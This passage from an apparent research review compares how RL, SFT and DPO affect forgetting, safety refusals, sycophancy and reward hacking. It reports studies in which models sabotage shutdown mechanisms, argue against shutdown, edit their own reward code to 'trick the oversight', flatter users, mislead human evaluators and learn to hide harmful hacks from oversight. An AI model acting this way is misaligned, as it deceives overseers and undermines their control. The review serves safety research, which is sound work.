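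When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against forward KL on the new task, the RL and SFT runs fell on a single curve that explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Reverse KL explained 93%, while measures of how much the weights or internal activations had changed explained between 34% and 58%. For the language models, the same kind of curve explained 71%, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise in their estimates.

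They also tested the explanation by changing the labels used for SFT. In the digit experiment, they could calculate the labels that were always correct and required the least movement. SFT on those labels forgot less than RL did. SFT on labels produced by an RL-trained network matched RL on both tasks. So in this setting, RL's advantage came from the distribution it reached, and SFT could reach the same distribution or a better one.

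This is close to what the amount view predicts, but the evidence from language models is weaker than the evidence from the toy digit runs. The RL language models mostly stay at low KL and forget little, while the SFT models mostly move further and forget more. A single curve can fit these two clusters well even if RL and SFT would cause different amounts of forgetting at the same KL. The digit runs are a better test because changing the labels produced SFT models with a wide range of KL values.

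### Why fresh samples keep a model close

Two differences could explain why GRPO moves the model less than SFT does. GRPO trains on answers the current model generates, and it makes wrong answers less likely. The science experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues point to the first difference, since training on the current model's answers moved the model less whether or not it also made wrong answers less likely.

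The proof shows why. With a reward of 0 or 1, each policy-gradient update pulls the model toward its own current answers with the wrong ones removed. That target is 1.6 nats away when the model is right 20% of the time, 0.69 nats at 50% and 0.11 nats at 90%. The target moves with the model, and its distance depends only on the model's current error rate, whereas an SFT dataset is fixed and can be far from anything the model would write.

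Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion about fresh answers in the language-model experiments of *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. For SFT, they used answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured forgetting as the average drop in performance on the other tasks, which included two sets of safety tests. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points.

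| New task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models learned instruction following. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient algorithm that does not compare rewards with a baseline, learned less than those trained with GRPO but also forgot little.

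In one of their experiments, SFT on a model's own correct answers caused severe forgetting, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. They had each model answer every training question five times, kept the correct answers and trained the model on them. A model that imitated these answers perfectly would be the original model with its wrong answers removed. In the digit experiment, SFT toward a similarly close target beat RL. But after training on general knowledge, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks, and its forward KL was 39 nats. Repeated passes over a few samples at a high learning rate had probably moved it well past the target. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the models also learned less.

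Models trained on new answers sampled at the start of each pass through the data matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT and forgot little or nothing. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run came close to GRPO, with slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting, so the result from the digit experiment roughly holds for language models too.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, offer a mathematical account. They describe a model as a mixture that shows its old behavior with probability b and the new behavior otherwise. If the two behaviors never overlap, the loss for SFT on new examples alone is

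ln[1 / (1 − b)] + (error on the new behavior)

The first term shrinks as b shrinks, so training drives the old behavior to zero even if the model has learned both behaviors perfectly. For RL, they assume an ideal policy that shows the old behavior with probability a. When the model reproduces each behavior correctly, the reverse KL from that policy is

b × ln(b/a) + (1 − b) × ln[(1 − b)/(1 − a)]

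which is lowest at b = a. With a = 0.75, abandoning the old behavior lowers the SFT loss by 1.39 nats and raises the RL loss by the same amount.

Much of this contrast comes from the setup, in which the RL target includes the old behavior but the SFT data does not. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that if a share of the SFT examples comes from the old behavior, the model keeps exactly that share. The theory therefore supports including old behavior in the objective more than it supports choosing RL. It also does not directly cover the GRPO runs by Shenfeld and colleagues, which had no KL penalty and used a reward that ignored old tasks.

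### Cases in which KL on the new task misleads

Chen and colleagues measured forward KL for their two smallest models and found a correlation of 0.52 with forgetting, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. GRPO always had less KL and less forgetting than SFT on the same task, but in other comparisons more KL did not mean more forgetting. After training on general knowledge, the small Qwen model lost 14.0 points at 3.0 nats when it imitated its own answers, but only 11.9 points at 9.2 nats when it imitated the larger model's. On arithmetic puzzles, GRPO moved the small Llama model 71 nats without any forgetting. A KL value that is harmless on one task can therefore occur with serious forgetting on another. Each estimate used only 100 examples, so some of the irregularity may be noise.

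A small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* compared runs with nearly equal drift. It trained a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters on school mathematics, then measured the share of its truthfulness and general knowledge scores that the model kept. One SFT run was deliberately harsh, with five passes through the data and a high learning rate. In another run, a fresh copy of the model began answers, the harsh-SFT model continued them, and the fresh copy learned from those continuations.

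| Training | Drift | Share of earlier scores retained |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh SFT | 0.01093 | 0.83 |
| Learning from the harsh-SFT model on its own partial answers | 0.01092 | 0.95 |
| On-policy RL | 0.01098 | 0.99 |
| Mild SFT | 0.00956 | 1.00 |

The first three rows do not establish the strong claim that on-policy training is safer even at equal distance, although they appear to support it. The drift score compares the wording of sampled text and is not a KL divergence, and two models can use similar words while assigning very different probabilities to the right answers. The harsh run also differed in more than the source of its answers, and mild SFT lost nothing while gaining the most in mathematics. The result is a reason to run a proper matched-KL comparison, but it comes from one small model and can't replace that comparison.

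There is also a more basic problem with measuring KL on the new task, since forgetting happens on old ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove that the fall in average reward on an old task is at most

B × √(KL/2)

where B is the range of possible rewards and KL is the forward divergence for whole answers to the old task's prompts. An accuracy loss of 10 percentage points therefore requires at least 0.02 nats on those prompts. KL on the new task can stand in for this only when the two tasks are similar.

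A Qwen vision-language model with 4 billion parameters was trained on five tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The table compares the model's average accuracy on the tasks, measured right after it trained on each one, with its average after it had trained on all five.

| Training | Right after each task | After all five |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% |
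| GRPO without a KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on the current task | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| Their method, CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% |

RL caused less forgetting than SFT, but still a great deal. A KL penalty on the current task helped this model somewhat, though not consistently across the three sizes tested. CPO, which instead discourages changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, kept KL on old-task prompts much lower than GSPO did. The amount view therefore still holds in a narrower form, in which forgetting follows how much the model's outputs shift on prompts where the old ability matters. For safety, those prompts are harmful requests, and none of these teams reported KL on them.

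### Safety after training for mathematics and programming

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) asked in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* whether RL on checkable tasks preserves safety. In their theory, the ideal policy under a KL penalty gives successful answers more often than the starting model does. This reweighting leaves the rate of unsafe answers unchanged if success is unrelated to safety, but can change it otherwise. Suppose half of a model's answers succeed, and 90% of the successful answers and all of the unsuccessful ones are safe. As RL makes success nearly certain, the share of safe answers falls from 95% toward 90%.

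Cho and colleagues also bound the change in the safety rate by the square root of χ² divergence. This bound is too loose to be very useful because it allows any change once χ² reaches 1, and even best-of-4 sampling reaches 1.29. The proof is also about ideal policies, whose responses to harmful prompts would stay the same if they earned no reward. But a real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on mathematics can alter its refusals.

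On five sets of harmful prompts, the RL-trained Qwen models were about as safe as they were before RL, or safer. The SFT models in the comparison were reasoning models that other teams had trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training algorithm.

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, ran a better-controlled comparison in July 2026. They started with four Qwen and Llama models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters that already had safety training. Each model learned mathematics or programming through SFT on worked solutions or through GRPO with automatic checking. The tests covered 15 aspects of behavior in six groups:

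- safety, meaning refusal of harmful requests with and without jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training
- factuality, meaning truthfulness and hallucination
- stability of opinions, including sycophancy
- social harm, meaning toxicity and stereotypes
- controllability, including stated attitudes toward correction, shutdown and power
- instruction following

Averaging over the two tasks gave 60 combinations of model and measure. Elcock and colleagues counted a score as unchanged if they could show statistically that it had moved by less than 5 percentage points.

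| Result | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of change | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
| Clear changes | 18 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Unchanged | 32 of 60 | 47 of 60 |
| Unclear | 10 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

Of the training methods, SFT changed controllability and safety the most. Under SFT, 28 scores improved, 30 declined and two stayed the same. "Alignment drift" here means any change from the original model, for better or worse, so SFT's larger total does not show that it made the models less safe overall. GRPO produced three clear changes, all in the largest Llama model, which resisted jailbreaks better and endorsed fewer stereotypes but hallucinated more.

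SFT's effects generally grew during training. One Qwen model's instruction-following score had fallen 7.4 points by the first checkpoint and 11.8 by the last. Sycophancy sometimes changed early and then partly recovered, while the model's internal representations kept moving away from their starting point. Developers who stop SFT early may therefore avoid only part of the change. GRPO models mostly stayed near their original scores throughout.

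Elcock and colleagues added a KL penalty to SFT for two of the models to test whether staying close to the original model would help. They counted changes on 112 scores, keeping the two tasks separate instead of averaging over them.

| KL coefficient in SFT | Average size of change | Clear changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 points | 32 of 112 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 of 112 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 points | 27 of 112 |
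| 0.5 | 2.29 points | 13 of 112 |

The strongest penalty halved the average change, as the amount view predicts. It pulled both helpful and harmful changes back toward the starting point. SFT with a penalty still preserved the original behavior less well than GRPO, whose KL coefficient was only 0.005. The coefficients are not directly comparable, because the SFT penalty is weighed against an imitation loss and the GRPO penalty against a reward.

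Elcock and colleagues reported penalty coefficients but not the KL divergence each model reached, so we don't know whether KL explains the remaining gap. SFT also used a learning rate four times GRPO's in mathematics and twice GRPO's in programming, with more than twice as many updates. GRPO may have preserved behavior because it trained on fresh answers or because it changed the models less. Each combination of model, method and task was run only once, so some individual changes may be due to chance.

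Training that moves a model further from its starting point can also make it safer. *Safety Instincts* (2025) describes RL that rewards confident answers in order to strengthen refusals. With a very weak KL penalty, the model withstood 99.7% of attacks, but its score on a reasoning benchmark fell by 5.6 points and its programming score by 3.7. With a penalty 50 times stronger, it had the best general capabilities and still withstood 98.3%. The model that lost more capability was slightly safer, so the law that Shenfeld and colleagues found for lost capabilities cannot simply carry over to safety, where the effect of moving further depends on what the training rewards.

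### Equal refusal rates, unequal losses

While these studies all examine what training does to a given model, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, kept the SFT fixed and varied the model's earlier training. They made six copies of a partly pretrained model with 1 billion parameters and trained each on 500 million more tokens of one kind of text, about 1% of the amount it had already been trained on. One copy was trained on ordinary web text, and another on safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques of them. All six then had identical SFT, which included examples of refusals.

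After SFT, the web and safety copies were within about one point of each other on refusals, capabilities and instruction following. Lu and colleagues then trained both with DPO on the same 60,000 general preference pairs. In a separate experiment, they used GRPO to teach both copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Neither kind of training targeted safety.

| Training after SFT | Refusals lost, web copy | Refusals lost, safety copy |
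|---|---|---|
| DPO | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |
| GRPO | 16.9 points | 6.1 points |

The table shows that RL on a checkable task can remove many refusals, although the results of Cho and Elcock might lead developers to expect otherwise. The models in the table were much less thoroughly trained, and the arithmetic task was almost entirely new to them, with accuracy rising from near zero to about 59%. The table does not show that GRPO is safer than DPO, because the two used different data and had different goals.

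The order of pretraining also affected how much refusal was lost. Two copies of a model were trained on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. Under DPO, the copy trained on the safety text last lost 34.8 points of refusal on one benchmark, while the other lost 50.7. Text about values and model behavior gave no consistent protection, even though it contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text. The benefit of the safety text shrank from 9.1 points when it made up about 1% of earlier training to about half a point at 0.0125%.

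The safety copy lost fewer refusals partly because it refused more in general, including more harmless requests. Its answers were not clearly less harmful, since a classifier's harmfulness ratings differed at most weakly between the two copies.

The copies' equal accuracy on the arithmetic task does not rule out a difference in how far training moved them, although Lu and colleagues argue that it does. Models with equal accuracy can differ in KL divergence, especially on harmful prompts. For example, two models might always choose the most likely opening for an answer. On some harmful request, the first gives a refusal a probability of 60% and the second 95%, so both refuse. If training divides the odds of refusing by 2.7 in each, the probabilities fall to 36% and 88%, so the first model complies and the second still refuses. Training has moved the first model by 0.12 nats on that prompt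 and the second by 0.04.

If something similar happened here, KL on harmful prompts might still track the loss of refusals. But developers could measure it only after training, so if they used the same algorithm, data and number of steps for both copies, they would not know in advance which one would lose more. Refusals often depend on the first few tokens of an answer, so developers would learn more by checking how probable those tokens are than by counting refusals alone.

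## Stated self-preservation and sycophancy as preference training proceeds

Preference training can give a model unwanted tendencies as well as weaken its refusals. Researchers have tracked two: sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them even when they are wrong, and statements that the model would rather not be shut down. The simplest form of the amount view predicts that both grow with the number of RL steps.

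### Questionnaires before and after RL

Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested this prediction in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They had language models write the test questions, and crowdworkers agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. The researchers then tested models of up to 52 billion parameters after zero to 1,000 steps of RLHF. In the sycophancy test, an imaginary user described their background and opinions, then asked the model to choose between two answers. A model unaffected by the user's opinion would match it half the time.

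On political questions, the largest model matched the user's opinion about 75% of the time before any RLHF. A thousand RLHF steps changed sycophancy by less than about 5 percentage points, while larger models were much more sycophantic than smaller ones. However, more RLHF strengthened the stated preference for avoiding shutdown, according to the summary of the results in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026). Before RLHF, models with at least 22 billion parameters chose the self-preserving answer to shutdown questions about 60% of the time, and smaller models about 50%. Larger models also expressed more desire to preserve their current goals and to acquire resources.

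The number of RL steps alone therefore cannot predict which tendencies will grow. Steps are a poor measure of how much training has changed a model, but a better measure would not remove the contrast between self-preservation and sycophancy, because both sets of answers came from the same series of models.

Sycophancy before any RLHF may occur only in some base models. A LessWrong post, *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*, repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's models. The base model davinci matched the user's opinion only 53.7% of the time, and a commenter reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. Perez suggested that a different scoring rule might explain the gap, but rescoring the answers barely changed the results. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were both sycophantic, but OpenAI used RL only for the second, so a model can become sycophantic without RL.

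### One preference model, two methods

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, came closest to comparing methods on a single disposition, sycophancy. They first had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data in terms of 23 features, then used a statistical model to predict from those features which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although people also favored truthful answers.

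They then optimized against the preference model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For best-of-n, they drew up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. For RL, they tested checkpoints from Claude 2's own training. In one test, the user asked for an analysis of a famous poem but credited it to the wrong poet. Best-of-n made models less likely to repeat the mistake, while RL made them more likely to. RL also made models more likely to praise arguments the user liked, and best-of-n made them less likely to change factual answers to suit the user.

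This looks like evidence that the algorithm matters, but the two experiments started from different models and used different prompts. Best-of-32 has a KL divergence of at most 2.5 nats from its reference model, but Sharma and colleagues did not report the KL divergence of the RL checkpoints. Claude 2 was also already sycophantic when RL began, which suggests that earlier training contributed.

Results were clearer when the score changed but the selection method stayed the same. Before scoring each conversation with the preference model, Sharma and colleagues prepended a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Best-of-n with these scores consistently selected less sycophantic answers than best-of-n with the ordinary scores.

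In another experiment, they prompted the helpful-only model to endorse users' misconceptions and used the preference model to select the best of 4,096 answers. On the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. An ideal scorer that always ranks truthful answers highest would have reduced this to about 25%, the share of misconceptions for which no sample corrected the user. Both scorers selected from the same number of answers, so the difference came from what they rewarded.

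### When optimization increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a rule for the direction of the change. Let p be the probability that the reference model agrees with a user's mistake. Let m1 be the average of e^(r/β) over its agreeing answers, and m0 the average over its other answers, where r is the proxy reward and a smaller β means stronger optimization. For ideal RL with a KL penalty,

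change in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (m1 − m0) / [p × m1 + (1 − p) × m0]

Agreement rises if m1 is larger than m0 and falls if it is smaller. The factor p × (1 − p) makes the change small when the model almost always corrects the user, unless the rewards differ greatly. Best-of-n follows a similar rule, but its weights depend on each answer's rank instead of its raw score.

The table applies the formula to a made-up model that starts out agreeing with 30% of mistaken users.

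| Reward for agreeing, compared with correcting | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point higher | 41% | 54% | 76% |
| One point lower | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| One point lower, but five points higher for 1 in 100 agreeing answers | 24% | 44% | 99% |

In the first two rows, the reward sets the direction of the change, and stronger optimization only makes the change larger. The third row is more troubling for developers because mild optimization reduces sycophancy, but stronger optimization then increases it. Tests early in training could therefore be falsely reassuring.

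Shapira and colleagues checked the rule on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Increasing n made best-of-n sampling more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts.

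A PPO-trained model was more sycophantic than its SFT starting point across all the prompts. This is weaker support for the theory because it comes from a single checkpoint and the reward models favored correction on most prompts.

By the same mathematics, subtracting the right amount of reward from agreeing answers keeps agreement at its original rate while changing the ordinary RL policy as little as possible. In the table's first row, that amount is one point. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model this way, and a real penalty would depend on a reliable detector of agreement, which the model might learn to fool during training.

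In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that users found excessively flattering. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of other reward models that had kept sycophancy in check.

### Answers that convince human evaluators

A model can also please people by making its mistakes harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long stories or to write programs. They then paid people to judge whether the answers were correct, allowing three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

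| Task and reward | Judgments that were wrong, before and after PPO | Incorrect answers that people accepted, before and after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general preference model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After PPO, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers, but the answers were barely more accurate. On the story questions, the trained models gave more coherent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

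The experiment's design may have caused much of this effect. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models never saw the stories, so they could judge only how plausible an argument sounded.

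Fluri and colleagues repeated the training with the general preference model, a newer Llama model, step-by-step reasoning and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, so their results do not rule out that RLHF sometimes misleads people.

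The two sets of experiments together suggest that PPO makes wrong answers more persuasive when the reward cannot distinguish truth from plausibility. Wen and colleagues tested people only on the models from before and after PPO, so we can't tell whether human errors grow steadily with training. They also did not test whether best-of-n with the same reward would mislead people as much.

### Sycophancy at each stage of training

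Newer studies use models whose developers published a checkpoint after every stage of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three such model families, measuring how often a model abandoned a correct answer after pushback, agreed with a user's stated opinion, or gave overly flattering or accepting responses to people seeking advice.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
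|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Abandoned answers | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Abandoned answers | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Shared opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Shared opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Shared opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
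| Flattering advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Flattering advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Flattering advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training, which used DPO or a close variant, raised only four of the nine scores, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Nearly all the increase in flattering advice happened by the end of SFT. OLMo 3's largest increase in shared opinions, 11.7 points, came during RL on tasks with checkable answers, which used no preference reward.

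These results count against the idea that sycophancy comes mainly from preference training, but they do not isolate the effect of the algorithm. SFT used about 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. Larger models also wrote much of the SFT data. Those models had been through preference training themselves and could have passed on sycophancy they learned from it.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect of DPO on OLMo 3. The study used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model tested had answered correctly, followed by short challenges such as "Are you sure?" OLMo 3 abandoned 12% of its answers after SFT and 32% after DPO. Yang and colleagues used longer, escalating rebuttals, which had already led the SFT model to abandon most of its answers. This may explain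 why they saw little further change after DPO.

In about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the preferred answer comes from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to give in to pushback. Blank and colleagues retrained OLMo 3 from its SFT checkpoint in several ways.

| Training after SFT | Correct answers abandoned |
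|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| DPO on all the pairs | 32% |
| DPO on the Qwen pairs alone | 35% |
| DPO on the Qwen pairs with the preferences reversed | 0.6% |
| SFT on the preferred answers | Less than half of DPO's increase |

The data contained almost no conversations in which a user challenged an answer, and the preferred answers did not agree with users more often than the rejected ones. Blank and colleagues argue that DPO picks up a faint statistical difference between the two Qwen models. If one model writes every preferred answer and another writes every rejected answer, the reward that best explains the preferences is

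r(y) = ln[P(preferred model writes y) / P(rejected model writes y)]

DPO therefore favors whatever the first model does more often than the second. In 15 further runs with other pairs of models, the log-ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's sycophancy. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious examples did not help, which suggests the signal is spread thinly across the dataset.

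These results give some support to each of the three views. Sycophancy grew with the number of Qwen pairs and reached the level of the official DPO model at 75,000 pairs, as expected if the amount of optimization matters. The algorithm also mattered. DPO had a larger effect than SFT on the same preferred answers, and six other losses that contrast good answers with bad ones raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. But reversing the preferences almost eliminated sycophancy, even though the loss and the number of examples stayed the same. Blank and colleagues did not report KL divergence, so the gap between DPO and SFT may partly reflect how far each method moved the model.

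Tülu 3 provides another test of the data's effect. Its official DPO stage slightly reduced the share of answers the model abandoned. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the answers with Qwen pairs, DPO more than doubled that share.

### Statements and actions

A stated wish to avoid shutdown may not predict what a model would do. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* makes this point about its own test, in which a model must choose between the words KEEP and STOP. A preference for KEEP in that test does not demonstrate a motive. Preference data can also directly reward statements of self-preservation if raters like answers in which the assistant sounds as though it values its work.

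SFT can teach a model to argue for its own survival. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training on answers that object to shutdown because accumulated context and unfinished work would be lost. Another model then tested the trained models in 36 scenarios involving shutdown, replacement and similar threats, and a judge scored their self-preservation from 1 to 10. One conversation scored 8 because the model argued strongly for its continued operation, though it did not refuse or deceive anyone.

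Other researchers have tested models' actions. *Existential Indifference* (2026) summarizes experiments by Palisade Research, a safety organization that ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Several, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. In one case, the sabotage rate reached 97% even with explicit instructions not to interfere. These models may have been pursuing the task rather than their own survival. The trials also used finished models, so they cannot show whether the behavior grew during RL or which training method produced it.

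*Existential Indifference* also describes a role-swapping benchmark that tests for self-preservation without asking the model about it. The model decides whether a new system should replace an old one, first in the role of the old system and then in the role of the new one. If it objects to the costs of switching only when it is the system facing replacement, its reasons are probably biased. Running this test and Palisade's on checkpoints at known KL divergences would test the amount view more directly than questionnaires do. But recent models often recognize that they are being tested, so each checkpoint might behave differently in ordinary use.

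## How reward hacking spreads under different training methods

A model that learns to cheat on one kind of task may start to cheat on others, or to deceive people in situations that its training never covered. A minor flaw in one reward can therefore become a much larger safety problem. Researchers have seen hacking spread after expert iteration, SFT and a relative of DPO, as well as after RL, so developers can't rule it out by avoiding policy-gradient RL. It is harder to tell which method spreads hacking most, because almost none of the studies matched models on KL divergence, and those that used several methods usually changed the model or the data too.

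### Expert iteration with and without retries

In an influential early experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models that had learned to be helpful but not to avoid harm. The training tasks rewarded increasingly serious kinds of gaming, beginning with flattery. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues recount in *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) that some of the trained models then edited the code that computed their own reward, which they had never practiced.

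McKee-Reid and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that had ordinary safety training. The first task rewarded it for agreeing with a user's philosophical views, and the second for overrating a user's bad poems. The third and fourth rewarded it for falsely reporting that a checklist was complete. After each task, the researchers fine-tuned the model on its successful attempts to game the task and used the updated model for the next one. They stopped a run if a task produced fewer than ten such attempts. The final test asked how many training episodes the model had completed. No file contained the answer, but the model could find and edit its reward function.

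In one version of the experiment, every attempt started from scratch. In the other, a model that failed received its score, reflected on how to improve it and tried again in the same conversation, for up to five attempts in total. Both versions had the same budget of generated text, and neither allowed retries in the final test.

Without retries, two of three runs stopped after the second task, and no model tampered with its reward. With retries, models tampered with their reward in two of three runs, though very rarely. In one case the model wrote that changing the function "will trick the oversight into giving me a higher score."

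The number of training examples does not explain the difference. The one run without retries that finished all four tasks used 702 examples, while the two finished runs with retries used 251 and 326. Retries changed which answers were available to reinforce. GPT-4o mini never gamed the harder checklist task in 10,240 fresh attempts, but did so in about 2% of conversations with retries. Some larger models gamed the task in up to 97% of conversations with retries, without any fine-tuning.

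This experiment limits the argument that on-policy sampling restrains change. Every answer came from the model being trained, but the retries led it to write answers it would almost never give on a first attempt. The evidence on tampering itself is weak, since there were only three runs of each kind and tampering was rare enough for chance to affect the results.

In *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024) used both expert iteration and SFT to train GPT-3.5 Turbo. They built eight multiple-choice datasets in which a dishonest or unhelpful answer could earn a high reward. They used four for training, which included familiar problems such as sycophancy, and the other four to test whether reward hacking spread to more serious situations.

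In expert iteration, the model trained on the best of its five answers to each prompt. After 15 rounds, it hacked 2.6 times as often on the four test datasets. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point when the model acted as an email assistant to 19 points when it selected code. In its private reasoning, the model also referred more often to the user's beliefs and to how its answer would be evaluated, both of which are useful for hacking many tasks.

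In the SFT runs, the model imitated hacks written by GPT-4. In other runs, the researchers kept the weights fixed and put 20 high-scoring examples in the prompt, a mix of hacks and acceptable answers. Across these experiments, hacking on unfamiliar datasets was 1.3 to 2.0 times as common as under the best baseline.

Expert iteration had the larger effect, but the two methods were clearly not matched, because expert iteration also involved much more training on hacks. It used 6,000 examples, all from prompts that the model could hack, while SFT used at most 600, only about half of them from such prompts. Under the rule for repeated selection that Sessa and colleagues proved, 15 rounds of best-of-5 with perfect copying would be equivalent to one round of best-of-30 billion, or a KL divergence of up to 23 nats. The real figure was probably far lower, because copying is imperfect and multiple-choice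 questions have few possible answers.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did not test PPO or DPO. They thought it plausible that hacking would spread at different rates under different methods, because methods differ in how strongly they discourage bad answers and how well they can learn rare, high-scoring ones.

### Imitating hacks and bad advice

Hacking can also spread when a model only imitates examples prepared by others. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* introduces 8,993 artificial tasks for studying this. In one, the model controls a drone surveying a burned warehouse, and its reward rises with the number of hot spots in the images. It can earn more by lighting new fires with a welding torch and deleting the torch from the flight log.

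The experiment used SFT to train GPT-4.1 on about 750 answers that a language model had written in advance. Hacking caused only minor harm in these training tasks. The experiment then tested GPT-4.1 on tasks where a successful hack caused serious harm and required the model to evade oversight.

| Training tasks | Successful hacks before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Minor harm, half with oversight | 28% | 78% |
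| Minor harm, no oversight | 23% | 50% |

In the second row, GPT-4.1 learned to avoid getting caught, although none of its training examples required this. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini showed almost no such change. But the tasks all had a similar structure, and every prompt stated that the model was undergoing RL and described exactly how the reward worked. GPT-4.1 may therefore have learned to maximize whatever reward a prompt describes, which is narrower than a general willingness to cause harm.

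*School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Mia Taylor and colleagues, reported that models that learned to hack harmless tasks also became misaligned in other ways. In the best-known case of broad misalignment from narrow training, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o in 2025, without using any reward, on 6,000 answers containing insecure code, written in response to programming requests. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment.

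In *Persona Features*, OpenAI researchers produced the same effect with incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After SFT on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make money quickly. Models trained on correct advice in the same fields did not become misaligned.

The researchers also mixed good and bad examples while keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with programming examples it appeared only when 75% contained insecure code. Since the method and the number of examples were fixed, the content determined whether misalignment emerged, as the third view predicts.

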